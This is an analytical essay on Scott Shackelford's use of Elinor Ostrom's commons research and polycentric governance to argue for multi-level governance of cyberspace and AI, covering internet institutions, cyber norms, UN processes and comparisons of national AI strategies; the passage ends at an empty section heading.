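# Scott Shackelford's case for polycentric governance of cyberspace and AI

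## Ostrom's theory of shared resources and why Shackelford took it up

In polycentric governance, several centers of authority have overlapping responsibilities and none controls the whole. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom used the idea to study American cities, and Elinor Ostrom later connected it to how fishers, farmers and herders look after resources they share. Scott Shackelford, a legal scholar at Indiana University, has applied it to cybersecurity and then to artificial intelligence.

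Shackelford's early research dealt with Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space. Their resemblance to the internet drew him to online governance, according to the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front. The Ostroms founded the Ostrom Workshop, a research center at Indiana University's Bloomington campus, in 1973. Shackelford was named its executive director in February 2020 (*IU's Ostrom Workshop appoints new executive director*, Indiana Daily Student, 2020), and he became the campus's vice chancellor for research in August 2025, according to the Workshop.

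### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Ostrom (1990) gives a numerical example in *Reflections on the Commons*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals for a season. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 unit and the other earns 11.

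A herder who overgrazes gets 11 instead of 10 if the neighbor holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the neighbor overgrazes too. Overgrazing is the better choice either way, so two herders who cannot bind each other to an agreement both end up with 0, although each could have had 10 if both had held back. The herder who takes the 11 is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

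The meadow is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are also common-pool resources. A weather forecast is not, because one person's use of it does not leave less for others.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with an article in *Science* on the "tragedy of the commons". Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Each herder receives the whole benefit of an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," Hardin concluded. On this view, a solution has to come from outside the group of herders. Some later analysts wanted the state to control such resources, and others wanted to divide them into private property.

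Ostrom accepted Hardin's arithmetic but disputed how widely it applies. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, point out that Hardin's logic depends on assumptions about what motivates people, what rules govern the commons and what kind of resource it is. Under open access, nobody has the right to keep anyone out of a pasture, but many real pastures belong to a defined community that decides who may enter and how much each member may take. Herders can often meet and change their rules, unlike the prisoners in the textbook version of their dilemma, who cannot change the terms that the prosecutor sets.

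In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom argues that so many economists had overlooked such communities because scholars often equated property with the right to sell. She and Edella Schlager distinguished five rights: to enter a resource, to harvest from it, to manage it, to exclude others and to sell or lease any of these rights. Many communities had managed a resource for generations without the right to sell or lease. In Schlager's study of inshore fisheries, fishers who could enter, harvest and manage were able to organize themselves, and the right to exclude outsiders strengthened their position.

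Laboratory experiments helped to show that Hardin's prediction of ruin is fairly accurate for anonymous strangers who cannot communicate, but not for people who can make and police an agreement. Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight people tokens to invest either at a fixed return or in a common resource that paid less as the group overused it. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the resource, while standard game theory predicted 64. Players who could not communicate invested even more than that. Once they could talk face to face, their joint earnings rose substantially, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum after paying for the fines.

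### The eight design principles

Ostrom wanted to know why some self-governing communities last for centuries and others collapse. She and her colleagues collected case studies and looked for the specific rules that successful communities had in common. There were none. Rules that worked in one place were absent or useless in another, and after weeks of failed analysis Ostrom moved up a level of generality. She looked for broader features that were present in the lasting institutions and missing from the failures, and in 1990 she published eight of them as "design principles":

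1. Clear boundaries: people know where the resource ends and who may harvest from it.
2. Proportionality: the rules suit local conditions, and what users receive is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the offense.
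6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition of the right to organize: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested institutions: where a resource is part of a larger system, small governing bodies work inside larger ones, each handling problems at its own scale.

Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom. She had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the economic theory of crime, in which a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offense. The first penalties in these communities were often far too small to do so. Ostrom came to see them mainly as information. An offender who gets a small fine learns that someone noticed, and everyone else learns that cheats do get caught, which matters to people who will restrain themselves only as long as others do.

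The inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, illustrates several of the principles. Ostrom analyzed the case in her 1990 book, using fieldwork by Fikret Berkes. In the early 1970s about 100 fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative developed a working system over more than a decade of trial and error. Every September they list all licensed fishers, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, and all usable sites, spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next. The fishers draw lots for a starting site. Each day they move one site east until January, then one site west until May, so that all have an equal chance at the migrating fish.

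Under the rotation, the fishers largely monitor one another. A fisher whose turn it is at a rich site will arrive early and find any trespasser, and the others will support the complaint because they want the same protection when their turn comes. The fishers have settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse. National legislation gives cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and the fishers deposit the signed list with the mayor and the local police each year. Ostrom's account of Alanya doesn't fully match the eight principles, since it describes neither a scale of rising penalties nor a higher tier of fishery institutions.

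Ostrom did field research on irrigation in Nepal, where she and her colleagues built a database that grew to 229 systems. Wai Fung Lam used the data to compare systems governed by farmers with systems run by government agencies. After adjusting for differences in environment, Lam found that the farmers' systems had significantly better-maintained canals, delivered more water to farmers at the far end, and produced more crops. The farmers in these systems met every year, wrote their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished violations. The comparison is strong evidence that farmers can govern irrigation well, but weaker evidence that handing them an agency's canals would produce the same result, because the systems were not randomly assigned to farmer or agency management.

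In her chapter in Ingram and Hong, Ostrom reports that Michael Cox reviewed 33 studies that had tested her principles on forests, pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries. He rated 24 as moderately or highly supportive, four as neutral and five as negative, one of them strongly so. Cox also reviewed over 100 studies with Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, and about two-thirds of those supported the principles. Some critics objected that herders in dry regions need flexible boundaries because the rain falls in different places each year. Others wanted to add conditions such as small group size and good leadership.

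Ostrom replied to the second group that group size and leadership help to explain whether people organize, whereas the design principles are meant to explain why an institution survives once people have created it. This limits how useful the principles are for building a new institution.

### From nested institutions to polycentric governance

Ostrom's design principles and polycentric governance are separate ideas, connected by her principle of nested tiers. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, notes that this principle evokes polycentric governance and that Ostrom made the connection explicit in the subtitle of her Nobel lecture.

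The term "polycentric" is older than the principles. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, traces it to a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren about American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, districts and agencies operate side by side. Reformers of the time considered this chaotic. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called such an area polycentric because it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They thought that whether the centers also formed a working system had to be judged case by case, based on whether they took each other into account when they competed, made contracts and joint arrangements, and had some central mechanism for resolving conflicts.

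Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' view on policing in the 1970s. The best size for an organization varied with the task. She and her colleagues found no large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods, but areas were more efficient when only a few organizations supplied radio communication and crime laboratories.

Shackelford (2016), in *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks*, quotes two definitions of polycentric governance from Michael McGinnis, a political scientist and former director of the Workshop. In the first, authorities with overlapping jurisdictions interact to determine what they and the citizens under them may do, and within what limits. In the second, which McGinnis calls the "basic idea", any group that faces a collective problem should be able to deal with it as it thinks best. The second definition is a recommendation rather than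 a description, but the two are easy to confuse. Evidence that many authorities already share a field does not establish that they should.

One argument for polycentric governance is that it draws on local knowledge. The fishers of Alanya knew which sites were good and how far apart the nets had to be. Ostrom thought that central officials could have learned this only by posting full-time staff to fish there. Several authorities can also try different rules at once and copy what works. McGinnis compares this institutional diversity to biological diversity, since both preserve options for conditions that nobody foresaw. Finally, when a single authority adopts a bad rule, everyone lives under it, but in a polycentric system other bodies may still be working and can sometimes step in.

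Overlap alone does not guarantee any of this. Every new governing body takes time and money to set up, and people must then spend more to get its attention. Groups differ greatly in how much they can spend. McGinnis warns that well-organized groups can push the burdens of their own cooperation onto groups that are too scattered to resist, and can use public authority to keep them scattered. In *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, a video from the Ostrom Workshop, he also criticizes his own school for relying too much on order emerging automatically and neglecting what participants must do to keep a polycentric system going.

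### What Shackelford took from Ostrom

Shackelford and Ostrom use the abbreviation IAD for different things. Shackelford says that the eight design principles are "known as the IAD Framework" and spells out the initials as "Institutional Analysis and Design". Ostrom's IAD, which stands for Institutional Analysis and Development, is a general scheme for studying any setting in which people make decisions that affect one another, such as a market, a legislature or a fishery. The analyst starts with the physical conditions, the community and the rules actually in use, asks how these shape the choices open to each participant, and then follows the interactions and their outcomes.

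Ostrom's team used the IAD framework to design the questionnaire with which it coded case studies, and the search for design principles grew out of that work. The framework is a set of questions that would be equally useful for studying institutions that fail, whereas the principles are findings about institutions that last. Shackelford lists the eight principles correctly, so the slip does little harm to his argument, but the wide use of the IAD framework is not evidence for the principles.

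Shackelford had fairly clear reasons for turning to Ostrom. The regions he had studied were regulated largely through international treaties, and *Cyber War and Peace*, a book proposal (Shackelford 2017), argues that rivalry among several major powers has made United Nations treaties increasingly hard to negotiate and ratify. He also saw overuse, weak enforcement and free riders in both the atmosphere and cyberspace. Ostrom had already extended her work from local resources to a global one in a 2009 paper on climate change, which Shackelford cites repeatedly. She argued there that global agreements are not guaranteed to work well without national, regional and local efforts behind them.

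Ostrom's theory has been extended to larger problems, but the field evidence for it still comes mostly from irrigation systems, forests, pastures and inshore fisheries, whose users can often meet and watch one another. Shackelford acknowledges that Ostrom developed her principles mainly for small-scale resources and that not all of them apply to climate change or cyberattacks, though he considers most of them still relevant.

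## How Shackelford applies Ostrom's principles to cyberspace

In *Toward Cyberpeace* (2013), a law review article, Shackelford proposed polycentric governance as an alternative to the growing control that states were claiming over the internet. His case studies were two private bodies that help run it, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). His 2014 book, *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations*, added chapters on technical weaknesses and on what companies and countries do about them. In a 2016 article on climate change and cyberattacks, he goes through Ostrom's principles one at a time. The 2017 proposal led to *Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age* (2020), in which he looks for lessons in how countries manage the deep seabed, Antarctica, outer space and the atmosphere.

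### Who governs the internet

Shackelford writes that the people running the internet from about 1969 to 1998 were mostly graduate students waiting for authority figures who never arrived. Engineers founded their own organizations, including the IETF, founded in 1986, which develops technical standards and has a reputation for judging ideas by their results rather than the proposer's rank.

The US government intervened in the running of the domain name system, which matches website names with numerical addresses. Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, had long looked after the system's master file. In January 1998 he redirected queries from the authoritative server to his own computer, as a "test". Hardly anyone noticed, although a few more keystrokes could have made every "dot-com" address unreachable across much of the world. An adviser to President Clinton warned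 him that he and the university would be liable if he continued, and the test ended within days. Later that year ICANN, a new nonprofit, took on the naming system under the oversight of the US Commerce Department. Shackelford mistakenly writes that the Federal Communications Commission took over this oversight in 2015. The Commerce Department kept it until its contract with ICANN ran out in 2016, and no other agency replaced it.

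Shackelford places these bodies on a spectrum. The IETF is at the bottom-up end. ICANN is near the middle, because it represents many interests but has some power to enforce its decisions and, when he wrote, still answered to a government. The state-led model that Russia and China favor is at the top-down end. Its supporters appeal to cyber sovereignty, the view that each state should control the internet within its borders.

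Supporters of these models clashed in Dubai in December 2012, when the 193 members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Eighty-nine countries signed the final text. An accompanying non-binding resolution endorsed multi-stakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society make rules together. It also declared that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". Two years later, at an ITU conference in South Korea, a Russian plan to let the agency allocate internet addresses made little progress, and Shackelford concluded that the multi-stakeholder arrangement would last for the foreseeable future.

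Shackelford also thinks this fractured system has made the internet less secure. This is awkward for him, because he recommends governance by many bodies but blames it for part of the insecurity. He needs a way to tell a working polycentric system from a merely fragmented one, and Ostrom's principles are his main candidate.

### The principles online

A fishing cooperative can list everyone entitled to fish. Shackelford finds that online, states set boundaries by law and communities set their own. *Governing the Internet of Everything* gives the example of Reddit moderators who try to keep trolls out of discussions. Neither kind of boundary protects the network as a whole. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a collection of hijacked household devices, crashed important internet services. The devices belonged to ordinary customers, whom no boundary rule would have excluded.

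Mirai also shows why proportionality is difficult. Manufacturers had saved money by selling insecure devices, and other people bore much of the cost. Shackelford interprets the principle as a level playing field on which companies do not pay for one another's omissions. He is especially concerned about the electrical grid, since an estimate by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge put the possible losses from an attack at up to $1 trillion. Farmers who share a canal can match each household's water to the labor it contributes, but nobody allocates shares of the internet. In practice, proportionality is left to ordinary regulation, such as the California law that has required makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features since January 2020.

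The internet comes closest to Ostrom's model in collective choice, which Shackelford discusses together with the right to organize. Engineers and companies write many of the rules they work under, and he argues that industry practices can evolve with the threats, whereas heavy-handed regulation may not. But Ostrom's principle is that most people affected by the rules should be able to help make them, and very few internet users take part in the IETF or ICANN. The Internet Governance Forum, created in 2006, is open to more kinds of participants but makes no binding rules. Shackelford repeats a description of it as a "toothless talk shop" and wants it revamped.

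Monitoring is hard because the skills and equipment for an attack are widespread and often have legitimate uses, so an inspector who found them would learn little. Shackelford turns instead to threat-information sharing. A bank that finds malicious software on its network can share the software's digital fingerprint and the addresses it contacts so that other banks can block both. But the reporting bank gains little and risks lawsuits and embarrassment. Every bank would therefore like to receive reports without making any, which is itself a collective action problem.

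Congress tried to lower the risk with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act lets the federal government collect and distribute threat information and lets companies voluntarily share it with the government and one another. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the act protects companies that share information from antitrust liability, lawsuits and disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Shackelford's 2016 article was already out of date in saying that such proposals had not yet become law.

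The act is temporary and has lapsed twice, most recently for a few days around the start of February 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

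Even a permanent law would not produce the kind of monitoring Ostrom described. The fishers of Alanya watched one another for breaches of rules they had all accepted. Companies that share threat data mostly watch outsiders, and they may not learn whether other members have failed to secure their own systems, which accounts for much of the free riding.

Shackelford bases his approach to sanctions on Ostrom's point that no infraction should pass unnoticed, and he expects markets and governments to respond together. He illustrates the difficulty with the theft of records from the US government's personnel office, which came to light in 2015. The Obama administration suspected China and struggled over how to respond. A small fine works in a fishing village because everyone can find out who broke the rule, but a government that breaks into another's computers can deny it, and the two have no common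 body to settle the facts.

Dispute resolution has gone better where one body controls something the parties want. ICANN set up an independent procedure for cases of cybersquatting, the practice of registering a company's trademark as a web address in the hope of selling it to the company. The panels that hear these cases can order the transfer of the address, but nobody has similar power over states.

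Shackelford argues briefly that cyberattacks have local, national and global effects, so governance needs nested institutions that work at each level. But the internet's institutions overlap more than they nest. The IETF is not a branch of the ITU, and neither is part of any country's cybersecurity agency. In an irrigation system, farmers on a side channel can take a problem they cannot settle to the body that runs the main canal, but a company attacked from abroad often has no higher body to turn to.

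### An illustration: one software flaw, four bodies

A hypothetical case shows how the levels could work together. A researcher finds a flaw in a program that thousands of organizations use to let staff work from home. She reports it privately to the vendor, which releases a fix. Criminals begin to exploit the flaw before every customer has installed the fix. A hospital notices an intrusion and sends the technical details to its industry's sharing group, whose other members search their own networks for the same traces.

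The national cybersecurity agency receives reports from several industries, publishes a warning and orders government departments to install the fix by a deadline. Some of the attacks come from servers abroad. The agency looks up the right office in the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, a product of UN negotiations described in UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), and asks for help shutting the servers down.

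No single body could have done all this, because the vendor cannot see inside the hospital's network and the agency cannot rewrite the vendor's code. But a business that never installs the fix still endangers others, and the sharing group may have no power to make it act. The foreign government may also ignore the request, particularly if the attackers work for it.

### Is cyberspace a commons?

Much of the internet consists of cables, routers and servers that belong to companies and stand on some country's territory. Shackelford quotes Seymour Goodman's line that "cyberspace comes to ground somewhere." The internet differs from a fishery because the owner of a network can cut off a customer who does not pay, and because reading a web page does not use it up.

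Shackelford concedes much of this. The US Department of Defense and NATO have called cyberspace part of the global commons, but he calls it at best a "pseudo commons" made up of many clubs. A club good is one that its providers can restrict to members, who can share it without depleting it. But he maintains that parts of cyberspace are overused. Spam takes up limited bandwidth, and a denial-of-service attack crashes a website by sending it too many requests. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford finds goods of every type online. A smart speaker is a private good, an online community is a club good, and some people regard cybersecurity as a public good like national defense.

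This concession weakens the case for applying the eight principles more than it weakens the case for polycentric governance. Ostrom found the principles in institutions for managing common-pool resources, so applying them to most of the internet is an analogy that still needs evidence. Polycentric governance does not depend on a commons, since the Ostroms developed the idea by studying cities and tested it on police departments. The collective action problem also remains, because one company's weak security endangers others regardless of who owns the cables.

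### Can small-scale principles work for billions of users?

Roger Hurwitz, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a later framework of Ostrom's to examine the prospects for regulating cyberspace. The framework lists conditions that make users more likely to organize themselves, and several are unfavorable online. Self-organization is easier when a resource is medium-sized, behaves predictably and stays in one place. Citing Hurwitz, Shackelford accepts that the large number of internet users makes self-organization less plausible.

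Shackelford proposes dividing the problem into manageable parts. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, he suggests that the best available arrangement may be many small, self-governing communities with common standards and baseline rules against free riders. He acknowledges there that small communities can ignore how their actions affect outsiders.

This is a good answer for problems that stay within one community, such as abuse on a discussion site. Cyberattacks spread between communities, so much depends on the baseline rules, and it is not obvious that anyone can learn from Ostrom's villages how to make such rules for billions of strangers. Shackelford's position is less bottom-up than his use of Ostrom might suggest. He had already given governments a large role in his 2014 book. In a passage that the international-relations scholar Renée Marlin-Bennett quotes in *Cyber Peace*, he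 writes that local self-organization can be insufficient and that regulators should use "a mixture of laws, norms, markets, and code".

### What cyber peace means

Shackelford calls his goal cyber peace. A 2011 ITU publication described cyber peace as a "wholesome state of tranquility", which Shackelford considers desirable but unlikely in the near future. He instead defines it as a network of institutions at several levels that clarify the rules for companies and countries. These institutions should help reduce the danger from online conflict, crime and spying to about the level of the other risks that companies and countries face.

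The definition also has a moral side. *Cyber Peace*, a collection Shackelford co-edited, presents it as four pillars: respect for human rights, the spread of internet access along with good security practices, multi-stakeholder governance, and stability together with sustainable development.

In her chapter of the collection, Marlin-Bennett asks what kind of thing cyber peace is. Some writers use the term for a condition, such as safety online, and others for a set of practices, such as defending networks. She reads Shackelford's 2014 book as combining the two, with cyber peace resulting when good practices accumulate into a sufficiently dense regime. The pillars do not answer her question because they are different kinds of things. Human rights are abstractions that governments put into effect through law, the spread of internet access is the diffusion of a technology, and multi-stakeholder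 collaboration is a preference for one form of governance. Marlin-Bennett also argues that a stable internet may make peace easier to attain but is not itself peaceful.

Her question matters for Shackelford's argument because, if multi-stakeholder governance is part of the meaning of cyber peace, the claim that polycentric governance promotes cyber peace is partly true by definition. Comparing cyber risks with other risks would be a better test, since the result could count against polycentric governance. Someone would first have to decide which risks to compare and how to measure them.

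### Norms and the UN process

Many of the efforts that Shackelford counts toward cyber peace aim to establish norms, which are shared expectations about proper conduct, whether or not they are written into law. In 2016, for example, the G7 stated that no country should conduct or support the digital theft of intellectual property. Shackelford also proposes borrowing from the Paris climate talks by encouraging countries to announce, before they meet, cybersecurity pledges that suit their own circumstances.

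He also includes the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2018. It fits the polycentric model well because companies and civil society groups can endorse its nine principles alongside governments. The principles include protecting elections from foreign interference and stopping companies from hacking back at attackers. They are not binding, and Russia and China have not joined.

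At the UN, small groups of government experts began discussing norms in 2004. The first group failed to agree because of American opposition, but the 2015 group settled on 11 norms, according to RUSI's *UN Norms*. One of these voluntary norms is that states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure. Only a few states had seats in these groups, as the German think tank DGAP points out, and each group was temporary. Two working groups open to all UN members followed, from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2025.

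In July 2025 the second working group agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Its first substantive plenary took place in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Two thematic groups will meet from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to the schedule of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. One covers emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other covers the capacity to protect it.

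States still disagree about what the process should produce and who may take part. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July meeting. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some states have blocked outside organizations by objecting to their accreditation, and that others complain this deprives the talks of expertise. The Mechanism is therefore open to every government but only partly open to the companies and technical bodies that Shackelford wants to include.

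In 2016, Shackelford saw progress in governments' recognition that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. Ten years later, only 37 states have published positions on the subject, Khotcholava (2026) notes in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. The UN Global Mechanism's permanence may not make states move faster. Delegates no longer have to argue about what will replace the current process, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* observes that they have also lost the deadlines that used to push them into agreement.

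## How Shackelford extends the approach to AI

Shackelford applied polycentric governance to AI in two law review articles. He wrote the first with Rachel Dockery, who specializes in cybersecurity and privacy law at Indiana University. In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) observe that regulators at the state, national and international levels were considering rules for AI with little sense of how their efforts could reinforce one another. They call for new approaches to nested governance, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China. A Cornell law journal published the article in 2020, and H2O's online casebook *AI and the Law* assigns three sections of the article as an overview of corporate and international AI governance.

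The word "nested" fits relations within the United States, the European Union and China better than relations among them. California belongs to the United States and France to the European Union, so each has a larger body above it that can settle some disputes. The three powers have no such body above them, so anything they arrange will be coordination between equals, which resembles Vincent Ostrom's neighboring cities more than Elinor Ostrom's nested institutions.

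In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (2022), Shackelford, Asare and colleagues compare national AI strategies. Shackelford and his co-authors wrote both articles before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the articles can't be taken as his view of how to govern today's most capable models. For his next book, *Forks in the Digital Road* (2024), Shackelford turned to the history of the internet. He and Bradner ask how it might have developed if, for example, its designers had built in encryption from the beginning.

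### The self-driving car

*Governing AI* gives special attention to autonomous vehicles. Shackelford and colleagues note in the 2022 article that after a crash, it may be unclear whether the owner, the software company or the car manufacturer is to blame. Several authorities also regulate vehicles. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle design, while states license drivers and set most liability rules.

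Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognize a pedestrian in heavy rain. The state could suspend the company's permit, the federal regulator could order a recall, and a court could award damages. The manufacturer could correct the software in all its cars, including those in Europe and China. Each can do something the others cannot. But regulators abroad may not learn of the defect unless someone tells them, and better coordination among the United States, Europe and China could ensure that someone does.

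The 2022 article also repeats three rules that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed in 2017. An AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, should disclose that it is not human, and should not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's approval. (The article places Etzioni's Allen Institute in New Zealand, but the institute is in Seattle.) The first rule would not settle the dispute over the crash, because the parties may disagree about who the operator was.

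Cars are a fairly easy case for polycentric governance because a car is in one place at a time, it needs a license plate, and a crash is hard to hide. None of this is true of a model that people use over the internet or download to their own computers. A CyberScoop opinion article, *AI doesn't care if it's in California or Texas. It just runs*, objects that state AI laws treat a borderless technology as a local issue. Coordination has been slow even for cars. *Future of AI Is in the States*, a study of American autonomous vehicle policies published after ChatGPT's release, notes that governments and scholars had yet to establish a common framework for governing AI.

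### Comparing the national strategies

By April 2020 more than seventy countries had published cybersecurity strategies, and many were doing the same for AI. Shackelford, Dockery, Isak Nti Asare, Anjanette Raymond and Alexandra Sergueeva looked for common ground in more than forty national AI strategies. They left out regional documents, including the EU's, and countries without a published strategy, such as Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

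The authors took seven themes from earlier analyses and listed keywords for each. A computer program counted these keywords in 27 national documents, which ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words. They generally included only one document per country to avoid giving extra weight to countries with several publications. They treated the number of mentions as a rough proxy for a government's priorities and also read the documents for meaning and context.

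They found considerable agreement about aims and much less about how to pursue them:

| Theme | Common ground | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People should be able to understand how AI reaches decisions, especially in public services | Uruguay wanted public bodies to make algorithms and training data available. India preferred explanations to the release of code. |
| Accountability | Those who use AI should do so within a responsible framework | Governments disagreed about how much responsibility belongs to the state, companies and civil society. None had a comprehensive set of rules. |
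| Security | Developers should build in security from the start | China, Singapore and South Korea wanted to use AI to promote security. France and Canada warned of mass surveillance. |
| Privacy | Many governments considered privacy fundamental | Canada called it a human right, Finland put more weight on making data available to business, and Russia did not mention privacy rights. |
| Fairness | Biased data can lead to discrimination | Few governments explained how they would measure fairness. France proposed audits, and New Zealand proposed more diverse developers and data. |
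| Human-centered design | People should keep control over AI decisions | Austria and Italy emphasized human rights, which some other governments left out. |
| Public benefit | AI should improve services such as health care, education and transport | India emphasized farming and access to medical care. Singapore planned fully automated immigration checks. |

Far more of the counted words fell under public benefit and accountability than under the other themes. Shackelford and colleagues concluded that national practices were converging, primarily around public benefit. They thought privacy was probably the most divergent theme.

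The word counts are weak evidence for this conclusion. The most frequent privacy keyword was "private", which usually appeared in phrases such as "private sector". The keyword "ethical" inflated the total for fairness, and Japan scored high on human-centered design largely because its government wrote about "human resources". The authors point out all these problems.

The authors don't discuss how the length and breadth of their keyword lists affect the totals. The accountability list has more than thirty entries, including "law", "model" and "framework", while the list for human-centered design has fewer than ten. The public-benefit list includes "public", "economy", "services" and "education", which are hard to avoid in a government plan for developing a new technology. The choice of keywords may partly explain why public benefit and accountability lead. The authors' close reading of the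 documents is more informative than the totals, and many of the differences in the table come from it.

The authors also list subjects they did not examine in detail, including military uses of AI, partnerships between governments and companies, and related technologies such as quantum computing. They describe their findings as a starting point. They add that approaches involving many kinds of organizations could be considered polycentric, but are not necessarily more robust or successful than other models.

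### From shared words to norms

Shackelford and colleagues hoped that areas of agreement would lead to norms for AI, like those governments have tried to develop for cyberspace, and eventually to customary international law. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A phrase in a national strategy can't become customary law this way unless governments also mean roughly the same thing by it.

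Governments can easily agree that AI should be "fair" and still set opposite rules for banks. One might call a lending algorithm fair if it ignores an applicant's sex. Another might want the algorithm to rate women's creditworthiness higher to make up for existing inequality, a possibility that the 2022 article discusses.

Publishing an aim does not necessarily change anyone's conduct, either. The authors found that the American strategy lacked a clear timeline, measurable milestones and sufficient funding. Aims can also change with the government. President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

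The finding about public benefit has a different weakness, which is that governments agreed most clearly on a subject where an international norm would make little difference. A government that uses AI to improve its hospitals benefits whether or not other countries do the same, so it has a reason to do this without a norm. Norms matter more where each country has a reason to break them, as with surveillance, and the authors found governments divided on that subject.

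The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed them. The principles aren't binding, but they are better evidence of an emerging norm than similar wording in separate documents, because endorsing a common text is a more deliberate act.

Shackelford and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They accept that broadly defined principles can become meaningless, and they ask who decides what is fair. They question whether any strategy can succeed without careful planning for how to carry it out, and note that the effects of national cybersecurity strategies are still unclear. They also argue that governments often overlook the technology industry's business model, which rewards clicks and has little place for human rights or personal autonomy.

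Because AI crosses borders, the authors think it is legitimate to question the value of national strategies. They answer that local, national and private efforts can be a strength if the people behind them communicate and coordinate. Otherwise they expect gridlock and "a chaotic fracturing of governance". They propose comparing national strategies with those of cities, states and companies to find out how much these efforts are coordinated. They also ask whether governments should replace separate AI and cybersecurity strategies with a single one for data and the internet.

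They suggest sustainable development as a common purpose for international work. They cite a 2020 study which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals but hinder 59. This shared goal might give governments a reason to talk, but it does not give them a way to deal with a country or company that refuses to cooperate.

### Which aims became law

The European Union, whose strategy the authors had excluded, made the clearest move from principles to binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) call it the world's first omnibus AI regulation. The Act builds on the EU's product safety rules and sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. For high-risk systems, it turns several aims from the national strategies, including transparency and human oversight, into legal requirements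 that take effect in stages.

The EU followed something like the path that Shackelford and his co-authors had in mind. An expert group appointed by the European Commission drafted voluntary guidelines in 2018 and published a checklist for organizations in 2020. The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines. Denmark's strategy had also said that national or EU legislation might be needed to fill gaps in existing law. But the EU could move from voluntary guidelines to legislation because its institutions can pass laws for its members. Governments that agree on principles at the OECD or the G20 have no such institutions there.

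China has also made some of its aims binding. In its 2017 plan, it proposed supervising AI from design to use. In November 2022, several government bodies issued rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI.

Susarla reports in *How states are placing guardrails around AI* that several U.S. states have enacted AI laws in the absence of meaningful federal regulation. California's S.B. 53 is one example. Shackelford and his co-authors had already called California by far the most proactive state, citing its 2018 consumer privacy law and its endorsement of a set of AI principles.

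Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, but Congress removed it from the final bill. That November, Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, with some exceptions, and called on Congress to set a national standard, according to Knapp's *Legislators should exert states' rights and regulate AI* (2025).

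The dispute matters for nested governance because the federal government is challenging the kind of local rule-making that Ostrom's seventh principle protects. Supporters of a national standard can reply that AI services cross state lines and that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow. Polycentric theory supports leaving room for local rules but does not define exactly where a state's authority should end.

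### What is the shared resource in AI?

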